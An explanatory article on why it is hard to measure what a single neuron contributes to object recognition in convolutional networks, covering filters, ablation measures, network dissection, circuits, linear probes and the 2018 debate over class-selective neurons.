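# Why it is hard to say what a single neuron contributes when a convolutional network recognises an object

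## What is a neuron in a convolutional network, and what counts as its contribution?

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a label for it, such as "car" or "bus". It computes the label through layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding. A training procedure adjusts the network's multipliers, called weights, over a large set of labelled pictures until more of the labels come out right, so no programmer writes a rule for wheels or windows. Such networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs*, say that a rival design, the transformer, took over in 2021, but in 2026 researchers were still trying to find out how convolutional networks work.

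It is hard to say what a single neuron contributes to a convolutional network's answer, even though anyone with a copy of the network can look up every weight and recompute every step. Some of the difficulty arises before any experiment. Researchers use the word "neuron" for at least three different things, and they measure "contribution" in ways that can give different results for the same network and picture.

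### Filters, rectifiers, pooling and scores

A small colour image might be 32 pixels by 32, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, say 5 by 5 by 3. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. The result is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The network then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats the calculation. A 5-pixel filter fits into 28 positions across a 32-pixel image and 28 down it, so one filter yields a 28-by-28 grid of numbers, called its activation map.

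Each filter detects one pattern, and a layer has many filters. In Li and colleagues' example, six filters produce six maps, which the network stacks. Each map is a channel, and the six filters together make up a convolutional layer. A filter in the next layer is 5 by 5 by 6 because it takes all six channels as input. Every neuron in the second layer can therefore use the output of every neuron in the first.

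After multiplying its inputs by its weights and adding the results, a neuron applies a rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged: f(x) = max(0, x). In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through a non-convolutional layer whose inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its sum is 0.666 and its output is also 0.666. Another has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its output is 0.

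Even in this small step, an input's contribution is hard to state because it depends on which downstream neuron we measure. Setting the third input to zero lowers the first neuron's output from 0.666 to 0.06. The other neuron's sum rises to about −2.47, but its output stays at 0 because the sum is still negative.

Pooling shrinks a map without using any weights. In the common version, max pooling, the network divides the map into two-by-two squares and keeps only the largest number in each, so a square holding 1, 1, 5 and 6 becomes a 6. This loses the exact position of a pattern, so a wheel can shift slightly in the picture without much effect on later layers.

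The network's final layer computes one number for each possible label, called the class score or logit, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), had 1,000 labels and so 1,000 scores. A last operation, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

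Some networks have an especially simple ending. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took several well-known networks, removed the layers near the end and had each remaining map pooled into a single number. The score for class c is then

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c F_k

where F_k is the pooled activation of neuron k and w_k^c is the weight that connects neuron k to class c. They read the weight as the importance of that neuron for that class. That is fair as far as it goes, but the weight is the same for every picture. What the neuron adds to the score on one picture is the weight times the activation, and a large weight on a neuron that outputs zero adds nothing.

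### Why a whole channel counts as one neuron

The number of neurons in AlexNet depends heavily on how a neuron is defined. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported 650,000 because they counted every position in every map separately. By that definition, the fifth layer has 43,264 neurons, because each of its 256 filters produces a 13-by-13 map. If each filter counts as one neuron instead, the fifth layer has 256 neurons and all five convolutional layers together have 1,376.

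Most work on what neurons mean uses the second count. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) takes the learned filter as the basic unit of computation, with a signal at every position in the image. Feucht and Bau mention that some researchers call the map a "channel" and keep "neuron" for a single position in it. The argument for counting the filter as one neuron is that all 169 numbers in one of those 13-by-13 maps come from the same weights, so they measure the same pattern at 169 positions. If each position counted as a separate neuron, a car that moved to the left would activate different wheel neurons, even though the network was still detecting wheels in the same way.

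The convention has a drawback, because a channel can raise a score at one place and lower it at another. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. In the earlier layers, channels with large positive effects tended to have large negative ones too. A single figure for such a channel gives only the net effect, which may be small because two large effects cancel.

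In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" much more narrowly, to mean a single weight. A 5-by-5-by-3 filter holds 75 such "neurons". They distinguish setting one weight to zero, which removes one connection, from switching off a filter. Findings about weights do not carry over to channels, even when papers on both use "neuron" in their titles.

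Researchers usually define a neuron as one filter together with its map of responses, and the neuron's activation as the number it outputs for a given image or patch.

### Activation, contribution and ablation

A neuron that responds strongly does not necessarily contribute strongly to the output. Melander and colleagues distinguish response from contribution with two terms from neuroscience. A neuron's receptive field is what drives it, and its projective field is its effect on the output. Its contribution combines the two. The simplest formula they discuss multiplies the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. The activation cannot be negative after a rectifier, but the gradient can, so a very active neuron may lower the score. They also found that contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were at every layer, because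 many neurons respond to something in the picture that has little bearing on the label.

The more direct way to find a neuron's contribution is ablation, which means switching the neuron off, usually by fixing its output at zero or at its average, and seeing what changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set the neuron's weights and bias to zero. Bau and colleagues force its output to zero and leave the rest of the network intact. They do not retrain the network afterwards, so the result measures how much the network, as it stands, relies on the neuron. It does not show whether the network could have learned to do without it. Studies of network compression had shown that a network can lose many neurons and recover its accuracy if training resumes.

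"See what changes" still leaves open what to look at. Three measures are common:

- the change in a class score on one image;
- the change in class accuracy, the share of test images of one class that the network labels correctly;
- the change in overall accuracy, the share of all test images that it labels correctly.

### A car, two buses and a wheel detector

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how the measures come apart. A network has three neurons in its last layer. W detects wheels, L detects a long side and Y detects yellow paint. There are two labels, with these scores:

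car = 2W

bus = W + 2L + Y

Each score is the weighted sum from above, with a weight of 2 from W to "car" and weights of 1, 2 and 1 from W, L and Y to "bus". The test set has three images. Image 1 is a car (W = 1, L = 0.2, Y = 0). Image 2 is a short bus (W = 1, L = 0.4, Y = 0). Image 3 is a long yellow bus (W = 1, L = 1, Y = 1.2). Ablating W means setting it to zero and recomputing both scores.

| Image | Car score | Bus score | Answer | Car score, W off | Bus score, W off | Answer, W off |
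|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: car | 2 | 1.4 | car, right | 0 | 0.4 | bus, wrong |
| 2: short bus | 2 | 1.8 | car, wrong | 0 | 0.8 | bus, right |
| 3: long yellow bus | 2 | 4.2 | bus, right | 0 | 3.2 | bus, right |

Removing the wheel detector, W, changes two of the network's three answers but leaves overall accuracy at two in three, so someone who looked only at that figure would wrongly conclude that W does nothing. The change is visible in class accuracy, which falls from 1 of 1 to 0 of 1 for cars and rises from 1 of 2 to 2 of 2 for buses.

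Zhou and colleagues note in the ablation paper that the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class drops when every class has the same number of test images. The example has one car and two buses, so the bus class counts double. A 100-point loss on cars and a 50-point gain on buses therefore leave overall accuracy unchanged. Class accuracy can likewise hide changes to individual images. If removing a neuron corrected the classification of one bus but made the other wrong, accuracy on buses would not change, and only an image-by-image comparison would show the effect.

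Measured by the class scores, W's contribution is the same on all three images. Its activation is always 1, so ablating it always lowers the car score by 2 and the bus score by 1. The outcomes differ because L and Y make the gap between the scores different on each image. "Car" leads by 0.6 on image 1 and by 0.2 on image 2, so ablating W, which shifts the balance by 1 towards "bus", puts "bus" ahead on both. On image 3 "bus" already leads by 2.2, and the shift only widens its lead.

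A neuron's contribution also depends on which score is followed. On image 2, where the right label is "bus", W adds 1 to the bus score but 2 to the car score, which is why the network gets the picture wrong. Melander and colleagues follow the highest score on each image, whether or not its label is right, so by their method W's contribution on image 2 would be 2, towards the wrong label. Both figures are correct, but neither predicts the network's answer by itself, because the answer depends on the difference between the scores.

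### Helps, hurts, redundant

The example gives three words a definite meaning. A neuron *helps* on an image if the answer is right with it and wrong without it, as W does on image 1. It *hurts* if the answer is wrong with it and right without it, as on image 2. It is *redundant* if its removal leaves the answer unchanged because the remaining neurons suffice, as on image 3, where L and Y keep "bus" in front. (With more than two labels there is a leftover case, in which removal swaps one wrong label for another. No accuracy figure registers it.)

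Whether a neuron helps, hurts or is redundant depends on the image. W has the same filter, weights and activation on all three test images, yet it helps on one, hurts on another and is redundant on the third. We therefore can't say whether W is useful overall without choosing which images to count and how much weight to give each. A redundant neuron can still affect the scores, as ablating W does on image 3. The remaining neurons may also still be needed, since removing L and Y together would change the network's answer for image 3 to "car". Shapley values are one attempt to divide the credit in such cases, by averaging a neuron's effect over every order in which the neurons could be added.

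The measures differ just as clearly in real networks. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, Zhou and colleagues ablated a neuron that responds to beds. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. With 365 classes, a large loss on a few of them barely changes overall accuracy.

Comparing class accuracy across papers requires knowing what guessing would score on each test. Bau and colleagues report that removing four neurons out of 512 lowered a network's accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Their test is a balanced two-way choice, ski resort or not, so guessing scores 50%. The bed figures come from a choice among 365 labels, where guessing scores about 0.3%. A drop of 17 points is therefore a much larger share of the network's accuracy above guessing in the ski resort test than in the bed test.

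The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. Experimenters usually use zero, but some use the neuron's average activation, reasoning that a neuron fixed at zero may put the network in a state that rarely occurs. Setting W to zero tests what the network does without a wheel signal, while setting it to its average removes only the information in that signal. In the car and bus example, all three images contain wheels and W is 1 on each, so it carries no information. Fixing it at its average of 1 therefore changes no score or answer.

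## How do successive layers turn pixels into the name of an object?

The car and bus example assumed a wheel detector, but a real network has to build one from pixels. It can't do this in one layer, because a first-layer filter covers a patch only a few pixels wide and a wheel usually covers far more. Filters in deeper layers cover larger patches of the image. If every filter is 3-by-3, one in the first layer covers 3 pixels across. One in the second layer covers three neighbouring positions in the first layer's maps, which together span 5 pixels, and one in the third layer covers 7. Pooling makes the patch grow faster from layer to layer.

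### From edges to whole objects

Neurons in the first layer mostly respond to edges at particular angles and to contrasts between colours. Given a picture of a car, the layer produces a stack of maps, with high numbers along the roofline in one map and along the door frames in another.

Each neuron in the second layer adds up these maps using its own weights. If it has positive weights on the horizontal-edge and vertical-edge maps, its total is largest where the two edges meet, at a corner. Negative weights lower the total when other patterns are present. For example, a neuron that detects horizontal lines might have a negative weight on the vertical-edge map, so that a wire mesh, which has lines in both directions, gives it a total near zero. In terms borrowed from neuroscience, an input with a positive weight *excites* the neuron, and one with a negative weight *inhibits* it.

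The rectifier passes the next layer the same zero for a patch that narrowly failed to match a corner as for a patch that looked nothing like one. Without the rectifier, extra layers would add nothing, because two weighted sums in a row amount to one, just as tripling a number and then doubling it amounts to multiplying it by six. After the rectifier, pooling discards the corner's exact position. Both steps permanently lose information that can affect the answer.

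People can look at first-layer filters directly, because their weights apply to pixels. Deeper filters apply to the maps produced by the previous layer, so a picture of their weights is hard to interpret. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, addressed this problem in a network much like AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet. They picked one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse down to the pixels. To undo max pooling, they recorded where each maximum had come from. This produced an image of the structure in the input patch that had caused the activation. They made such images for the nine strongest activations of each neuron they examined.

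In the second layer they found neurons that responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer neurons responded to textures such as mesh, and to text. Fourth-layer neurons were more specific to particular classes, responding to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. Fifth-layer neurons responded to entire objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The nine patches for one fifth-layer neuron seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

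They also measured the effect of pooling. A small shift or enlargement of a picture changed the first layer's activations drastically, but the top layer's much less. Rotating the picture generally did change the network's output, except for objects that look the same from several angles.

The weakness of this method is that somebody has to look at the images and decide what they show. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, calls this subjectivity a major limitation and notes that the person looking is typically someone who developed the method. Zeiler and Fergus did make one independent check. They used a grey square to cover the part of a picture that appeared in a neuron's reconstruction, and the neuron's activity dropped sharply, so the reconstruction at least showed the right part of the picture.

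### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the inspection with a score. They assembled a dataset of pictures with labels, mostly pixel by pixel, for 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions where it was above that level. They then compared those regions with the regions that each concept occupied:

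IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by a neuron's regions and a concept, divided by the area covered by either or both, with each area summed over the dataset before dividing. If a neuron's regions cover 100 pixels, wheels cover 150, and 50 pixels lie in both, the score for "wheel" is 50/200, or 0.25. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04, and it was named after the concept with the highest score.

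That threshold is low. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. It is low partly because the neuron's region includes only the 0.5% of positions where it responds most strongly, so a concept that fills much of the dataset can't score highly however well the neuron detects it. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. The method also can't identify the concept a neuron detects if that concept is missing from the dataset.

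People described the neurons as well. In Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, raters looked at the patches that most excited each neuron of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and judged whether a short description fitted. These are the neurons with a description that the raters accepted:

| Layer | Neurons | With accepted description | Colours and textures | Materials | Parts | Objects | Scenes |
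|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Neurons clearly shift from colours and textures towards objects over successive layers, but not in separate stages. Object neurons are already as common as colour and texture neurons in the third layer, and no layer has more than 17 neurons that represent parts. Many neurons in every layer have no accepted description. Raters accepted fewer automatic labels than human-written ones, especially in the early layers: 37% against 82% in the first layer, and 71% against 91% in the fifth.

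The mix also depends on what the network learned to do. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) compared two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The object network had more neurons for parts, with the largest share around the fourth layer, while the scene network had more neurons for whole objects, although it was trained without object labels. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in the last convolutional layer of a deeper scene network, the 16-layer VGG-16, matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier. One neuron in that network responded to aeroplanes, though the training labels included only places such as airfields and hangars. Used alone with a simple cut-off, it separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet pictures with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues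 report that a network trained to colour in grey photographs, which never received colour as input, had almost no colour detectors.

### How a curve, a dog's head and a car come together

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network's weights to explain how one layer's responses produce the next layer's, which a list of what neurons respond to doesn't show. They studied InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014 trained on ImageNet, and traced circuits, their term for small groups of closely linked neurons and the weights between them.

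Their simplest circuit detects curves. Its curve neurons each respond to a different orientation and take most of their input from cruder curve and line neurons in earlier layers. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each early curve neuron to a later one. When both respond to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron's total is high if short stretches of curve lie end to end along that path. Early neurons for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. Across the family of curve neurons, the pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation.

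ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for dog features. Its dog-head circuit spans four layers. Over three layers, one set of neurons detects heads facing left and a mirror-image set detects heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other at every step, which sharpens the difference between them. The next neurons take positive input from both sets and so respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

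Position matters throughout this circuit. The neurons for a head with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the side where it should be. At the final step, the excited area extends in a different direction for each orientation, so that the snout ends up in the same place. The network could have used a cruder method, such as a neuron that responds to fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced one that takes account of position.

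One car detector combines three neurons from the layer below, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it at the top of its patch of the image and inhibit it at the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. Car bodies excite it, mainly at the bottom.

An example with invented weights shows the effect of the inhibition. Windows count +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, wheels count −1 at the top and +1 at the bottom, and a car body counts 0 at the top and +1 at the bottom. A stack of tyres has wheels at the top and bottom, so it scores −1 + 1 = 0. The front of a house with windows on two floors scores 1 − 1 = 0. If the negative weights were zero, each would score 1, which would count as weak evidence of a car.

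The same weights make the wheel neuron's effect on the car detector vary from picture to picture:

| Picture | Total | Car detector's output | Output with the wheel neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Upside-down car | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car with a bicycle on the roof | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Car in long grass, wheels hidden, with a bicycle on the roof | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 2 |

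The wheel neuron has the same weights in every picture, but its effect on the car detector varies. It raises the detector's output by 1 when the car is upright. When the car is upside down, it changes nothing, because the detector's total is negative with or without it. If the car has a bicycle on its roof, the bicycle's wheels cancel the effect of the car's own wheels. If grass also hides the car's wheels, the wheel neuron lowers the detector's output, even though the picture shows a car.

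The evidence for these circuits is uneven. For curves, Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments, including tests on artificial images and a version of the circuit with hand-set weights that behaved much like the original. They had not yet tested the dog circuit by editing its weights. They also set aside many smaller weights, which may matter in combination. The next layer spreads the car detector's signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, instead of keeping it in one neuron.

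### Reading the label from a middle layer

The object's name depends on all the neurons in a layer together, so another approach is to measure how well the name can be predicted from a whole layer's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a classifier, which they call a linear probe, to each of several layers. Each probe computes one weighted sum of the layer's activations per label, as the network's own last layer does. Alain and Bengio trained only the probes and left the network unchanged.

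On ResNet-50 with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, a probe on the raw input was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, from 76% to 77% between the seventh and eighth blocks.

Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into a single number, so the probe on the first block had 256 inputs and the probe on the last had 2,048. The extra inputs could explain some of the improvement but not all of it, because the error still fell from 77% to 51% between blocks 8 and 13, which all have 1,024 channels.

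It may seem odd that labels get easier to read while layers keep discarding information. If a network computes Y from the picture X, and Z from Y alone, then Z can't hold more information about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the amount of information that two quantities share. Alain and Bengio's illustration is a photograph of a lion, printed once as an image and once as the raw numbers in the file. The numbers leave nothing out, but nobody could find the lion in them before it attacked. A probe measures how easily a weighted sum can extract the label, which is a matter of arrangement, and later layers arrange the information better.

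Successive layers can arrange information better even without training. In a small network for handwritten digits with random weights, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Digits are an easy task, but the result is a reason not to treat a good probe score as proof that a network has learned the relevant features.

Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, also studied VGG-16, taking the 100 ImageNet pictures that most strongly activated each neuron and counting how many belonged to each class. In the early layers, most neurons responded strongly to many classes. In deeper layers, more neurons had only a few classes among their top pictures, and neurons in the same layer differed more in the classes that excited them. This fits the other findings, since an edge, unlike a dog's face, can occur in a picture of anything. However, a neuron's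 top 100 pictures are a tiny part of a collection of 1.3 million, and they leave out all its moderate responses.

### Clusters of labels and noise

Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, combined the two approaches to measure each filter's contribution. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, then fixed the weights up to a chosen layer and trained a new output layer on top of it. They then silenced every weight in the new output layer except those from one filter, and recorded what that filter alone added to each of the ten class scores.

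A single filter can barely identify objects by itself. In layer 13, the last convolutional layer, each filter alone gave the highest score to the same label whatever the picture showed. Its average effects were more informative. For each filter, Tzach and colleagues put these averages in a 10-by-10 grid, with the true label down the side and the class score along the top. They divided every entry by the largest and kept those above 0.3. A typical filter in layer 13 had nine entries left, which formed a block they call a cluster, where pictures of any of three labels raised the scores of those same three. Strong entries outside a cluster count as noise because they raise the score of a label that the filter doesn't reliably pick out.

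In one of their examples, the cluster consists of labels 1, 5 and 8. If the numbering follows the dataset's usual order, those are cars, dogs and ships, so a cluster need not be a group a person would put together.

| Layer | Accuracy from this layer | Noise entries per filter | Clusters per filter | Labels per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.5% | 19.6 | 1.36 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 85.2% | 18.3 | 1.46 | 2.1 |
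| 7 | 93.1% | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 94% | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.62 |
| 13 | 94% | 1.5 | 1 | 2.88 |

On this account, later layers work better because their filters are less noisy, and the network finds the label by adding up the outputs of many filters that each support several labels. Layer 13 has 512 filters, each with a cluster of about three labels, so any given label is in the clusters of roughly 150 filters. When the picture shows a dog, those filters give "dog" about 150 units of support. The other two places in each of the 150 clusters are shared among nine rival labels, so each rival gets about 2 × 150 / 9 = 33 units. Filters whose clusters don't include a rival slightly lower its score on average, and Tzach and colleagues put the final signal-to-noise ratio above 5. Because so many filters support each label, the network still works without some of them, and removing about 150 of the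 512 at random left accuracy at around 94%.

The measurements support a weaker claim than the paper's title. Accuracy was already 93.1% at layer 7 and rose by less than one percentage point after that, despite a large fall in noise. The fall wasn't steady either, since noise typically rose in the layers just after a pooling step, such as layers 8 and 11, which the table leaves out.

Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, extended the method to more labels and another network, and found the same general trend. Their results for VGG-16 on a hundred classes also contain a clear exception. Noise fell from 988 entries per filter in layer 2 to 16 in layer 10, and then rose to 277 in layer 13. Their formula for the ratio of signal to this noise is

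(labels per cluster × clusters per filter × number of labels) / noise entries per filter

which gives about 2.6 for layer 4, 32 for layer 10 and 4.7 for layer 13. Accuracy was 43.9%, 75.2% and 74.5%. So the ratio dropped to about a seventh of its value between layers 10 and 13, and accuracy hardly moved. Meir and colleagues regard the last three layers as redundant for such small pictures. They also acknowledge that the ratio can't rank different networks: EfficientNet-B0, a newer design, was noisier than VGG-16 at its best layer and still more accurate.

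A filter's cluster also depends on the new output layer that the experimenters trained on top of the filter's layer. For a filter in layer 7, that output layer bypasses layers 8 to 13, which use the filter in the complete network.

### The effect depends on later layers

A neuron can have a clear description, such as "wheel", and still have no fixed meaning for the answer. Its activation reaches the class scores only through the later neurons that take it as input, and through the neurons that take those as input, and so on. For a small change in the activation a, the change in a class score S is

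∂S/∂a = Σ (product of the weights along a route)

where the sum runs over every route from the neuron to the score on which all the neurons in between are active. A neuron that outputs zero closes every route through it. In VGG-16, a neuron in layer 10 has 512 × 512 × 512, or about 134 million, routes to the end of layer 13, even without counting positions in the maps separately. Some routes raise the score and others lower it, and each new picture opens a different set. Switching the neuron off altogether is a large change that can open or close routes itself, so even this sum doesn't predict the result of an ablation exactly.

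An early experiment showed that the part of a picture a neuron responds to can differ from the part that most affects the label. Zeiler and Fergus slid their grey square across a picture of a car and recorded the response of the most active fifth-layer neuron and the probability of the right label. The neuron responded to text on the car, but the probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the most active neuron responded to people's faces, while the label depended on the dog.

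Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 neurons in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random blends, each a different weighted mixture of all the originals. The next layer could undo the mixing exactly, so the altered network gave the same answer as the original to every picture. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80%. They concluded from this drop that training lines up individual neurons with recognisable concepts. Accuracy doesn't require that alignment, however. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a similar network, they reached 51.9% accuracy on the original neurons and 51.7% on the blends.

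## What happens to recognition when one neuron is switched off?

A neuron's effect on recognition depends on every later layer, so its weights alone don't show what would happen without it. Researchers therefore switch the neuron off, run the network again and count the answers that change. Two groups did this in 2018 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. One found that neurons with a strong preference for a single class matter no more than the rest, while the other found that losing one such neuron can severely reduce the network's accuracy on a particular class.

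### The ablation experiment

The experimenter has a trained network classify a set of labelled images not used in training, and measures its accuracy overall and on each class. The experimenter then sets one neuron's output to zero at every position in its map and has the network classify the same images again. Subtracting the new accuracies from the old ones gives the overall drop and the drop for each class. The experimenter restores the neuron and repeats the test with the next one.

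The fifth layer of AlexNet has 256 neurons, and the usual test set for Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place, has 200 images per class, or 73,000 in all. Testing the whole layer takes 257 runs through the test set, one with the layer intact and one with each neuron switched off. Those runs produce nearly 19 million classifications and yield 93,440 drops in class accuracy, one for each pairing of neuron and class. Much of the dispute is about how to summarise these drops.

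In a cumulative version of the experiment, the experimenter switches off more and more neurons, usually in random order, leaves them off, and plots accuracy against the number switched off. If accuracy stays high until many neurons are off, the network doesn't depend heavily on any small group of them.

### Selective neurons and average damage

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) starts from a question about generalisation, or how well a network does on images it has never seen. A large network can memorise its training images even with randomly shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising thousands of separate answers uses more of a network's capacity than learning a general pattern, so losing any one neuron should be more likely to damage a network that memorises.

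They tested three networks: a small one without convolutions for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They trained versions of each with different fractions of the labels shuffled, then removed more and more neurons, taking them only from the last three layers in the two convolutional networks. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer removals, although more shuffling didn't always lead to an earlier loss. They measured accuracy on the training images because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new images.

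The link between generalisation and robustness to neuron removal also held without any shuffling of labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that generalised worst. In another batch of 192 networks with different training settings, the area under the removal curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, where 1 would mean that the networks ranked in the same order on both measures. Robustness to removal is a good sign of generalisation in these networks, though a correlation can't show that one causes the other.

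They then asked whether the neurons that researchers most like to study, those that respond mainly to one class, matter more than the others. They measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average activation on all the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on bedrooms and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

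Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity with the rise in the network's loss on test images. The loss, which training reduces, is high when the network gives the right label a low probability. In the digit network, selectivity and the rise in loss were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective neurons raised the loss no more than removing unselective ones.

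The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to interpret because selectivity rises from layer to layer, while removing neurons does the most damage in early layers. These trends alone would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage when all the layers are analysed together. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. It is safer to conclude that selectivity doesn't predict average damage in the layers where selective neurons are most common.

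They also found that batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each neuron's activations, made networks more robust to the removal of neurons and made individual neurons less selective. They suggested that highly selective neurons may even harm a network, and that studying such neurons to understand networks may mislead researchers.

However, the formula measures preference for a single class, and a neuron can detect something easy to name without having such a preference. For example, a neuron that detects fur might respond equally to five animal classes out of ten and not at all to the others. Its selectivity would be only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a finding about "interpretable" neurons, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

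### Beds, waterfalls and signs

Zhou and colleagues replied in their ablation paper the same year. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on ImageNet and on Places, removed one neuron at a time, and looked at the drop in accuracy for each class as well as the average.

The bed neuron was in the Places version of AlexNet. Switching it off lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 200 test images per class, that is a net loss of about 46 correctly classified youth hostels and 30 bedrooms. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points, a net loss of about 146 images across all 365 classes, so these two classes account for roughly half of the drop.

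Another neuron in the same network responds to waterfalls. Without it, accuracy on the waterfall class fell by 50 points, and accuracy on fountains and hot springs fell too. In the version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a neuron that responds to trade signs on a white background mostly reduced accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. In these examples, the classes whose accuracy fell most matched the images that excited the neuron. Accuracy rose slightly on a few classes, which had no obvious connection to what the neuron detects.

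For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer, removing that neuron alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Yet in the three AlexNet layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted for Places, removing a single neuron never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Picking the worst drop among 365 classes makes every neuron look more important than it is, since some class will do badly by chance. A check in the same paper suggests that chance isn't the main explanation for these drops. Zhou and colleagues mixed the layer's neurons into random blends, as the earlier work on labelled concepts had done, and removed one blend at a time. The worst class drops were smaller for the blends than for the original neurons, with the same test images and number of classes.

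They also removed neurons in groups. For each class, they first removed the neuron whose loss hurt accuracy on that class most, then the one whose loss did the most further damage, and so on. Averaged over all the classes, removing five neurons lowered class accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random neurons made a negligible difference. They chose the neurons using the same images that they used for the final figures, so the real damage is probably somewhat smaller, but only a very large error could close a gap of 40 points.

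### How both findings can be true

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the result they were replying to: in their network too, the more selective neurons tended to cost less *overall* accuracy. But the more selective neurons also tended to cause larger drops in their worst-hit class. An invented comparison shows how the same neuron can rank low on one measure and high on the other. Suppose a network has 365 equally common classes:

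| What the neuron's removal does | Largest class drop | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|
| Costs one class 50 points and leaves the others alone | 50 points | 0.14 points |
| Costs every class half a point | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

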